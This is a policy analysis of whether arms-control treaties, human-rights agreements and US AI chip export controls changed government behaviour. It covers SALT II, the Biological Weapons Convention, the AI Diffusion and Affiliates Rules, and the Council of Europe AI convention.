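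Even the smaller estimate is uncertain, because France and China were finishing their last series of tests while diplomats negotiated the ban. France said in advance that it would stop testing and sign. The prospect of a treaty may have led the two countries to carry out some of those tests sooner, and may then have helped end their testing.

The United States also had its own reasons to stop nuclear testing, and could have done so without the treaty. It had carried out about half of all the tests in history, so it had more data than any other country and would learn the least from another test. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) warned that if it resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up.

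Countries have tested nuclear weapons on 10 occasions since the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, and none of those countries had signed it. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times from 2006 to 2017. This may not show that signing prevents tests, because a government that plans to test has a good reason not to sign. India and Pakistan have not tested since 1998, although neither has signed. The treaty may have made testing disreputable enough to deter countries outside it, or both countries may already have learned what they needed.

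The nuclear test ban treaty probably helped to end French and Chinese testing, and its monitoring network makes secret tests riskier. It also gives other governments a standard to cite when a country threatens to test. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) shows UN officials citing it this way. The more immediate restraint on the United States and Russia seems to be that each expects the other to follow if it tests.

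### SALT II, observed but never ratified

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never held one. His successor, Ronald Reagan, had campaigned against the treaty. Yet in *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) recalled deciding in 1982 that the United States would not "undercut" it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He hoped the policy would help new negotiations on arms reductions.

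The policy affected which weapons the United States kept in service. SALT II allowed each side 1,320 launchers for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, a total that also included bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. In 1985 a new Trident submarine was about to take the United States over the treaty's ceilings on missiles of this kind, so the navy took an older Poseidon submarine out of service for dismantling. The following year Reagan decided to dismantle two more. This is better evidence that an agreement affected behavior than the absence of nuclear tests, since the navy gave up particular submarines when it had to do so to stay within the treaty's limits. However, the submarines were old, and the navy would have retired them before long.

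The Soviet Union also retired older missile submarines as new ones entered service, but it did not make the treaty's main reduction. If SALT II had been in force, it would have imposed an overall ceiling of 2,250 missile launchers and bombers from the end of 1981. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a critical account from the mid-1980s, put Soviet forces at least 250 above that ceiling. Both governments were willing to keep their forces from growing past certain limits while they waited for ratification, but Moscow would not scrap hundreds of weapons for a treaty that the Senate might never approve.

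Reagan ended the policy of observing SALT II on 27 May 1986. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives repeated Soviet violations as his main reason. It also notes that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The United States could thus accuse the Soviet Union of violating terms that legally bound neither country. To leave, Reagan only had to announce the decision and equip one more bomber. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Poindexter told him that fitting a 131st B-52 with cruise missiles would mean "passing out of technical observance of SALT II".

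An arms race did not follow. In August 1986, the president promised "utmost restraint" and said the United States would keep retiring older forces as security allowed (Reagan Library, 1986). This suggests that much of the earlier restraint had come from budgets and military plans. SALT II probably had a modest effect, bringing forward the retirement of a few submarines and giving both sides a common way to count.

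### A ban in force without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans its parties, which now number nearly 190, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a violation can take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

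The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, and it then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. From 1973 it expanded the work through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes and factories, together with military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many Western scientists believed them. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and ordered it shut down, though the US government still doubts that all of it stopped.

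The Biological Weapons Convention may have helped the Soviet Union hide its biological weapons programme. The convention permits work with dangerous microbes for vaccines and other peaceful purposes, so the Soviet Union could present a weapons laboratory as a medical one. Membership also made it look like a country that had given up these weapons. The United States had destroyed its own stocks, so a secret Soviet arsenal would have no American counterpart.

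But the United States had renounced biological weapons on its own in November 1969, before the convention existed, so the last advantage did not come from the treaty. Soviet work on these weapons dated from the 1920s, and the government hid most of its military research whether or not a treaty covered it. Some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. The expansion after 1973 is consistent with Soviet leaders seeing an opportunity in the ban, but also with a separate push to catch up with Western molecular biology. The convention clearly failed to stop the programme and probably made outsiders a little slower to suspect it. There is much less reason to think it caused the programme to grow.

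In 1995 the parties began negotiating to add verification, and by the spring of 2001 their chairman had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected both the draft and the whole approach behind it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that they would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference reviewing the convention adjourned without an agreement.

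The American objection is a clear case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The objection may have been sincere, but the other governments could have adopted the protocol without the United States and did not. Several had spent years trying to weaken the draft, and few wanted to open their own laboratories while American ones stayed closed.

### Do empty promises make things worse?

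Research on human rights treaties offers a way to look across many cases for governments using agreements as cover. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) studied 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They scored each government every year on a five-point scale of murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, based mainly on the US State Department's annual reports. They compared these scores with the number of major UN human rights treaties, up to six, that the government had ratified, allowing for wealth, trade, population, democracy and the government's past record.

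Governments that had ratified more of the treaties were, if anything, more repressive. For an average democracy with average links to international campaign groups, the model gives these probabilities:

| Treaties ratified | Chance of widespread repression | Chance that repression is rare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 21% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 9% |
| 6 | 30% | 7% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that governments risk little by ratifying human rights treaties because the monitoring bodies cannot enforce them. A repressive government gains some legitimacy by joining, which makes it harder for other governments to press for more. They also found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records. Campaigners can use the norms written into the treaties to embarrass a government that has ignored its promise. They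 call the combination of these two effects the "paradox of empty promises".

In Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's other tests, the finding that campaign groups help holds up better than the finding that treaties hurt. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimated effect of ratification shrank by half, from −0.069 to −0.034, and was no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that governments ratified more treaties over time while the people writing the annual reports became stricter. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for something similar by comparing reports on 15 countries before and after those countries joined the torture convention, and found no consistent increase in coverage. But the sample is small, and the writers could have applied a stricter standard without making the reports longer.

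They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratification encourages repression or merely fails to stop governments that were already getting worse. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that signing a weak treaty improves a government's behaviour, but are much weaker evidence that it does harm. Applying them to weapons requires further caution, because activists can often find torture victims, while almost nobody outside Biopreparat knew what it was making.

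### What good compliance proves

Many governments keep their treaties without any threat of punishment. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two scholars of international law, argue that governments sign agreements that suit their interests and then tend to follow them, partly out of bureaucratic habit. They attribute most violations to vague wording, lack of money or staff, or events beyond a government's control. Their remedy is better management, with more help, more openness and better ways to settle disputes. They consider sanctions expensive and think only great powers can use them effectively.

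*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is high, but argues that this may be because the treaties ask governments to change little. It gives the example of a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts about as many mistakes at fifteen concerts there as at fifteen in a rival district that has not cut its support for music, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has not considered that the orchestras in her own district may now be playing easier music. Governments similarly choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

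The measure they propose is "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deep treaty needs stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal. In simplified form, a state will keep its promise if

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

G is what a country gains by cheating once, B is what the treaty is worth to it in each period, and n is the number of periods for which the other side suspends cooperation in response. δ is the weight the country gives to the next period compared with this one. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100% and δ is 0.95. A treaty cutting tariffs by 5% will hold if each side threatens to suspend it for two periods after a violation. A threat to end cooperation forever makes the sum in brackets equal to 19, but even that threat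 cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The nuclear and biological cases fit this argument fairly well.

| Government and treaty | How much it had to change its plans | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United States, test ban | Very little, since it had stopped testing in 1992 | Has not tested |
| United States, SALT II limits | Retire a few old submarines early | Did so until 1986 |
| Soviet Union, SALT II reduction | Scrap about 250 launchers and bombers | Kept them |
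| United States, biological weapons ban | Very little, since it had renounced them in 1969 | Kept its stocks destroyed |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons ban | Close a large secret programme | Expanded it |

Reagan's condition of "equal restraint" was a punishment strategy of the kind Downs and colleagues describe, and it supported a shallow limit for about four years. The SALT II reduction fits their account less exactly, because the Soviet Union had no duty to make it before the treaty was in force.

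They admit that their measure is hard to apply, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty. They suggest estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the preceding years, but the test ban shows how far apart such estimates can be. Both methods also miss any change that governments make during the negotiations. The Chayeses reasonably reply that negotiating a treaty can change what governments want, so the obligation may look shallow by the time they sign.

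### When treaties have their effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. It uses methods from medicine, where researchers pool many trials of the same treatment. According to Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. One of Hoffman's co-authors told Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported enough detail to combine their results. The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

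*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that trade and finance treaties generally achieved their aims. It found no significant intended effect for treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or maritime affairs. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

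This supports Downs and his colleagues against the Chayeses on enforcement, but it does not settle the dispute, because governments choose where to include enforcement clauses. They may include them mainly where they already intend to comply, or where violations are easy to punish, as in trade. Poirier and Hoffman also say that many of the treaties may lack enough good studies. Security treaties are especially hard to evaluate because there are few of them and no comparison group of great powers without nuclear weapons. A few treaties could have worked well even if there is no measurable effect on average.

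Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects of treaties in studies that measured change from signing. According to Democracy Without Borders, effects were much smaller at ratification, and there were none at entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty may influence governments more than the legal steps that follow. If so, a treaty that stalls after signature could already have had most of its effect.

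A government may also change its policy for reasons of its own and then sign a treaty that matches, in which case the signature reflects the change but doesn't cause it. *Before ratification*, a study of the timing of treaty effects, suggests that a state that wants a treaty to enter into force may adopt policies that benefit influential groups in a partner country, to win their support for ratification there. If so, these early policy changes depend on a real prospect that the treaty will take effect, and they should become rarer once governments stop believing it will.

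## AI chip export controls that were issued but not applied

Export controls on AI chips are national rules, not treaties, so their history is weak evidence about whether several governments would keep a shared promise. American controls do extend abroad, though, to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and they can still apply when a foreign owner resells the chips.

The controls are better evidence of what happens to limits on compute once they become burdensome. Exporters and friendly governments press for relief, new officials inherit rules they dislike, and rivals retaliate. A treaty limiting compute would face much the same pressures, and the United States would probably use the same licensing office to carry it out.

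### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule was meant to spread AI to users who posed no security concern while keeping advanced American technology from strategic competitors. Earlier controls had required licences to export advanced chips to China, most of the Middle East and Chinese companies elsewhere. The new rule extended this requirement worldwide, then relaxed it to different degrees for three tiers of countries.

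The top tier consisted of 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and many shipments to them were exempt from licensing. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier and still faced the tightest restrictions. All other countries, including Singapore, Brazil and Poland, a NATO ally, were in the middle tier, and each faced a limit on how much computing power it could receive.

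Small orders were exempt. Export Compliance Daily put the limit for each customer at 26.9 million units a year of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that American export rules use. The White House described this amount as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

The rule also required a licence from BIS to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties.

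The AI Diffusion Rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with a few provisions. The delay gave companies time to prepare. It also left almost all the work of applying the rule to Donald Trump's administration, which took office a week after the rule took effect.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and some American allies had been protesting. Mondaq reported at the time that BIS had announced no plans to change the older controls on China. The new administration seems to have objected to restricting friendly countries rather than to chip controls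 in general.

The timing suggests that the rule was dropped because the government changed. An administration that supported the rule might still have softened it in response to the same protests, but it probably would not have abandoned the whole framework two days before companies had to comply.

### In effect, but with no working duties

Commerce had not repealed the rule. A repeal required a new regulation, and by January 2026 the department had taken none of the necessary steps. The rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules. Commerce's announcement was unclear about the status of the rescission, describing it as "announced" in the web version and "initiated" in the PDF.

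Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the Commerce Department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting them. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

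GAO treated the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce as two separate actions. Commerce had only promised the repeal, so there was nothing yet for Congress to review. The refusal to enforce was final because staff already had their instructions and no consultation was pending. It applied to every company the AI Diffusion Rule covered and governed their future conduct. GAO therefore concluded that the refusal was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

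Commerce objected that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, as agencies routinely do because they can't pursue every violation. GAO distinguished the case from a year in which the Education Department did not penalise student borrowers for missing payments. The borrowers' duties had not changed, since they still owed the payments and interest kept accruing. Commerce, by contrast, had ruled out enforcing any part of the AI Diffusion Rule against anyone, and was acting as if it had already repealed the rule. GAO found that the rule was still law, but that the rights and obligations it created "no longer function in practice". Commerce had also weakened its case by predicting that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market.

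The GAO decision did not revive the rule. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the country tiers and the control on model weights. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the repeal's statement that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The rule had been law for 22 months. Companies did not have to comply with it for the first four, and the government had promised to ignore violations for the other 18.

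This caused some difficulty even for companies that disliked the rule. Parts of it restated or reinforced earlier guidance, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers report that it was unclear for 18 months whether those parts still applied. BIS eventually kept two pieces of the rule, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips.

The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared in lists of the ten largest importers of AI chips. All four were in the rule's middle tier, so its limits would have applied to them. It is hard to estimate how much Chinese use the limits would have prevented, because Chinese firms might have rented from top-tier countries or from many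 small data centres that stayed within the exemption.

### The Affiliates Rule and the rare-earth truce

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the Affiliates Rule into effect on 29 September 2025, without a long waiting period. Until then, a company on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted foreign organisations, could avoid the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that the list did not name. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50% (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

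If one listed company owns 30% of a chip distributor and another owns 25%, their combined share is 55%, so an exporter must treat the distributor as if it were on the list. The test also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the restrictions cover the third as well, although the listed company's indirect share of it is only a quarter.

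The rule applied the same test to owners on a list of military buyers and to some people and companies under Treasury sanctions, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025). If a customer's owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied, even if the owner subject to it had the smaller stake. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out or apply for a licence.

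In October 2025 China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls covered some goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used this method for semiconductors. On 30 October, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, under which each government would suspend its new controls for a year.

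The Affiliates Rule had applied for six weeks when its suspension began on 10 November 2025. Although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued the rule, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension in a television interview, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025). The BIS notice (2025) said the suspension would end on 9 November 2026 unless it was extended. The licence requirements would then take effect again, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule* (2025).

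Bessent announced in September 2026 that the truce would last two more months, according to Mondaq (2026). BIS extended the suspension on 5 November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason and did not consider the public comments on the rule. China's Ministry of Commerce announced a matching extension on 9 November (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The extension covers six notices from 2025, which Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists as numbers 55 to 58, 61 and 62.

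China has suspended only some of its mineral controls, and one of the pauses runs on a slightly different schedule.

| Control | Introduced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five rare earths and some battery, graphite and superhard materials | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
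| Chinese ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that a separate Chinese ban on supplying the American military also remains in force. China therefore kept much of its leverage during the truce. The licensing that began in April 2025 covers metals critical for the high-performance magnets in missiles, electric vehicles and wind turbines, and officials can slow it without announcing a new policy.

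The two governments were still negotiating a longer truce at the end of November. That month Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond. If the talks fail, both sets of controls could return within weeks.

### Was the Affiliates Rule a bargaining chip?

The exchange in Busan looks very much like a trade in bargaining chips. Each government suspended a control on the condition that the other did the same, and both later extended their suspensions to the same date. The American official who announced the deal worked for the Treasury, not for the bureau responsible for export security. Six weeks of enforcement had also shown that the rule could work, which should have raised the probability China assigned to the rule's return (p in the earlier model of leverage).

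It is much less clear that American officials wrote the Affiliates Rule in order to trade it away. BIS described it as a way to close a loophole, and the Treasury already used a similar 50% test for its sanctions. Officials may have wanted the rule for its own sake and only later found it useful in negotiations. The order of events also casts doubt on whether the rule succeeded as leverage. If China expanded its rare-earth controls partly in response to the rule, the truce did little more than return both governments to their positions in September, before either had acted.

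Another possibility is that each government mainly wanted to avoid harm from its own controls, and may have welcomed a respectable reason to stop. The Affiliates Rule requires American exporters to investigate who owns their customers and to refuse sales they would otherwise make. China's restrictions reduce sales by its own mining and refining companies and encourage other countries to find new suppliers, as American officials have been urging them to do.

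The two readings are hard to tell apart because the United States would agree to the same truce under either. Suppose the Affiliates Rule benefits the United States by 3 points and the Chinese controls harm it by 6. Trading the rule for the removal of those controls would leave the United States 3 points better off. Now suppose instead that applying the rule harms the United States by 1 point. It would sign the same deal, but it would also have been willing to drop the rule for nothing. The difference would appear only if China restored its controls. The United States would then have good reason to restore the rule in the first case, but in the second it would do so only to put pressure on China.

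What happened in November 2026 gives some support to the idea that costs mattered, at least to China. On 19 November the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to AI chips, and five days later China still extended its pause on the gallium and germanium ban. A government that was strictly trading one restriction for another might have demanded something in return or let the ban resume. But five days is a short time to change a policy, and China may simply have wanted to protect the talks. The short extensions are evidence against the idea that costs mattered, since a two-month suspension keeps the threat close while negotiators work on a larger deal.

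On balance, both governments used their controls as bargaining chips after October 2025, but bargaining is a weaker explanation for why the United States adopted the Affiliates Rule. The suspension probably weakened the rule, because a listed company that owned 50% of a subsidiary has had more than a year to sell a small stake and drop below the threshold. Exporters have had the same time to prepare, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring have urged them to set up ownership checks on the assumption that the rule will return. Companies that follow this advice are paying some of the costs of complying with the rule while it is suspended.

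### The remote-access rule

The regulation that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced the control on remote access, which did take effect, on 19 November 2026. A foreign data centre can give Chinese and other restricted companies up to 12 million TPP of computing power before its suppliers need a licence.

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by doubling its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations and multiplying the result by the bit length of the numbers involved. National Law Review puts Nvidia's H100 at 15,832 TPP, so it takes 758 H100s to pass the threshold.

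| Nvidia chip | TPP of each chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers at one site and another 400 at a second site that shares its workloads, each site is well below the limit, but the combined total of about 12.7 million TPP exceeds it. The new control does not cover data centres in the United States, so the operator could rent out the same chips from there.

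This is stricter than the AI Diffusion Rule in one respect, because that rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large. But this is also much narrower, since it depends on who uses the chips instead of sorting the whole world into tiers. However, BIS added a separate licence requirement for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

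Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. After that they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift, so an operator that ignores the deadline may not have broken a specific rule. But it would risk losing access to new American chips, which may be enough to make a growing data centre comply.

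BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control that required licences for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. Despite its earlier advice about computing services, the bureau now maintains that the control always covered data centres abroad where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has told companies that broke the control under this reading to come forward voluntarily.

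With the AI Diffusion Rule, the government declared that a written duty would have no effect. Here it does nearly the opposite, claiming that companies have had a duty for three years that few of them knew about and that it had not publicly enforced. The claim may not survive a court challenge, but if it does, companies will have learned that ignoring an unenforced control can be risky.

Early signs suggest that the government means to apply the remote-access rule. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) staff have published answers to common questions and instructions for filing the monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister had already announced that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS has also said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example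 with import restrictions.

No enforcement case had become public by early December, but the rule was only two weeks old. A better test will come after 17 February, when officials will have to decide what to do about data centres that have not applied for a licence. Some may be reluctant to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's lawyers take this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement within the government, and BIS must issue the licences and investigate violations.

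Enforcement will also be difficult to judge from outside. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule does not give the evidence against each of the five countries, or show how much of the problem new licences would solve compared with better policing of the old ones. Fewer shipments to Malaysia could mean that the control is working or that the chips are being shipped by another route.

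The remote-access rule could still become part of the trade talks. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, more than a month before the licensing deadline, and the government could suspend the remote-access rule the same way. The public can also comment until 19 January, so BIS could change the terms before the deadline for ordinary administrative reasons.

### H200 sales to China

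Permission to export can also go unused. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said it would review applications to sell certain AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy covered chips below 21,000 TPP (total processing performance), subject to a second limit on memory speed. The MI325X just qualified at 20,919 TPP, while Nvidia's newer B200 was over the limit at 36,000.

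As conditions of the policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security capped the volume of chips that could go to China at 50% of the volume sold to American customers, and required sellers to screen their buyers. The American government would also take a 25% cut (Loveless, 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*).

Allowing exports did not lead to prompt deliveries. A case-by-case policy lets a company apply for a licence, but it does not require officials to grant one quickly, the company to accept the conditions, or Chinese buyers to place orders. China's government also helps decide what enters the country, and inaction by any of these parties can stop a sale.

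Inaction has opposite effects on restrictions and permissions. Chips could move more freely after Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but H200s stay where they are if a licensing office does not process the application to export them. Officials can therefore do a lot to keep chips out of China by delaying licenses, even after political leaders have announced that sales may go ahead.

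Delay also makes the permission less valuable, because a Chinese buyer who waits a year for an H200 receives a chip that has fallen further behind what its American competitors can use. According to National Law Review's figures, one B300 has as much processing power as about 3.4 H200s.

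## AI treaties, summit pledges and US–China statements

An international agreement on AI, unlike an export control, works only if several governments, and sometimes companies, do what they said they would. Since 2023 they have tried a binding treaty, a set of company pledges, a UN forum and a series of statements by the American and Chinese presidents. None of these sets a shared limit on compute or model capability, so they all require less of the participants than a cap on AI development would.

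### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. In May 2024 it adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which it opened for signature that September (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party promises to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must set up independent domestic oversight and report on its progress within two years of joining. A Conference of the Parties would discuss problems and recommend how to interpret the treaty, but it could not punish anyone.

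The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. No single government can block it, so this threshold is much easier to meet than that of the test ban treaty, which all 44 listed countries must ratify.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The convention was therefore not in force. Even if four more signatories had ratified it then, a three-month waiting period would have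 delayed its start until 1 February 2027.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries are all members, but the EU signed on their behalf and none has signed separately. The three will probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. Some of these have only just started the process. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, the local news site Meta.mk reported that officials still had to analyse the convention and bring national law into line with it before ratifying.

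Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article about the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that domestic approval is slow. The second is that the Conference of the Parties would start work once the convention was in force, and its interpretations might gradually narrow governments' freedom to regulate AI. Governments may not want this if their competitors stay outside the convention. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the legal form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights when they sign it, and can put off being bound by it.

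The same conference could also encourage governments to ratify. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws on interviews about the negotiations, points out that the first countries to ratify will write the conference's rules of procedure. Hoxtell thought the convention would probably get enough ratifications to enter into force. A single ratification in two years fits Jimoh's explanation better, but it also fits governments that have slow parliaments and feel little urgency.

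The Council of Europe's older cybercrime convention, which had the same ratification threshold, gives some idea of what is normal. It took from November 2001 to July 2004 to enter into force. To match that pace, the AI convention would have to take effect in April 2027, which would require four more ratifications by the end of December 2026. It will probably take longer, but it is too early to call it abandoned.

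The Council of Europe has developed a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects people's rights. Hoxtell reports that 100 participants from 30 countries attended a training course on it in June 2025. Attendance shows some demand for help with AI regulation, but it is little evidence of whether governments will ratify the Council's AI convention, because they can use the method without signing it.

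### What the convention leaves out

If a city uses AI software to decide who gets public housing, the convention covers the city and any company that runs the software on its behalf. It might not cover a private landlord who uses the same software to choose tenants. Governments must address the risks from private companies, but each can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". A government must declare its choice by the time it ratifies and can change it later.

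The Dutch Treaty Database shows three declarations so far. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States and Britain have made no declaration and need not unless they ratify. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the arrangement a "get-out clause" for the private sector. That is a little harsh, since a government that used it would still have to take some action on private AI, but the convention does not specify how much.

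Three other exemptions matter more for the most powerful models. The convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a very capable model for a year with little constraint from the convention, even in a country that had applied every principle to private firms.

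The European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiation that produced these gaps. According to Hoxtell, the Commission wanted the convention to cover companies by default, with a right for governments to exempt them. The American negotiators would accept only a convention that left companies out unless a government chose to include them, because Congress had passed no general AI law for them to rely on. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans, who largely won. The Americans also wanted the convention to cover national security, partly so that China could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The EU's governments, which had just insisted on exempting national security from their own AI Act, opposed this and won.

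Companies seem to have realized early that the convention would require little of them. Hoxtell found that their attendance at the negotiating sessions dropped considerably after a working draft appeared in July 2023.

The negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to keep the support of the United States and like-minded countries. The United States signed the convention, but Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" to ratify under President Trump. If Hoxtell is right, the other governments accepted weaker rules and will not get American participation in return. They also cannot easily restore the stronger rule once the convention is in force, because every party has to accept an amendment before it takes effect.

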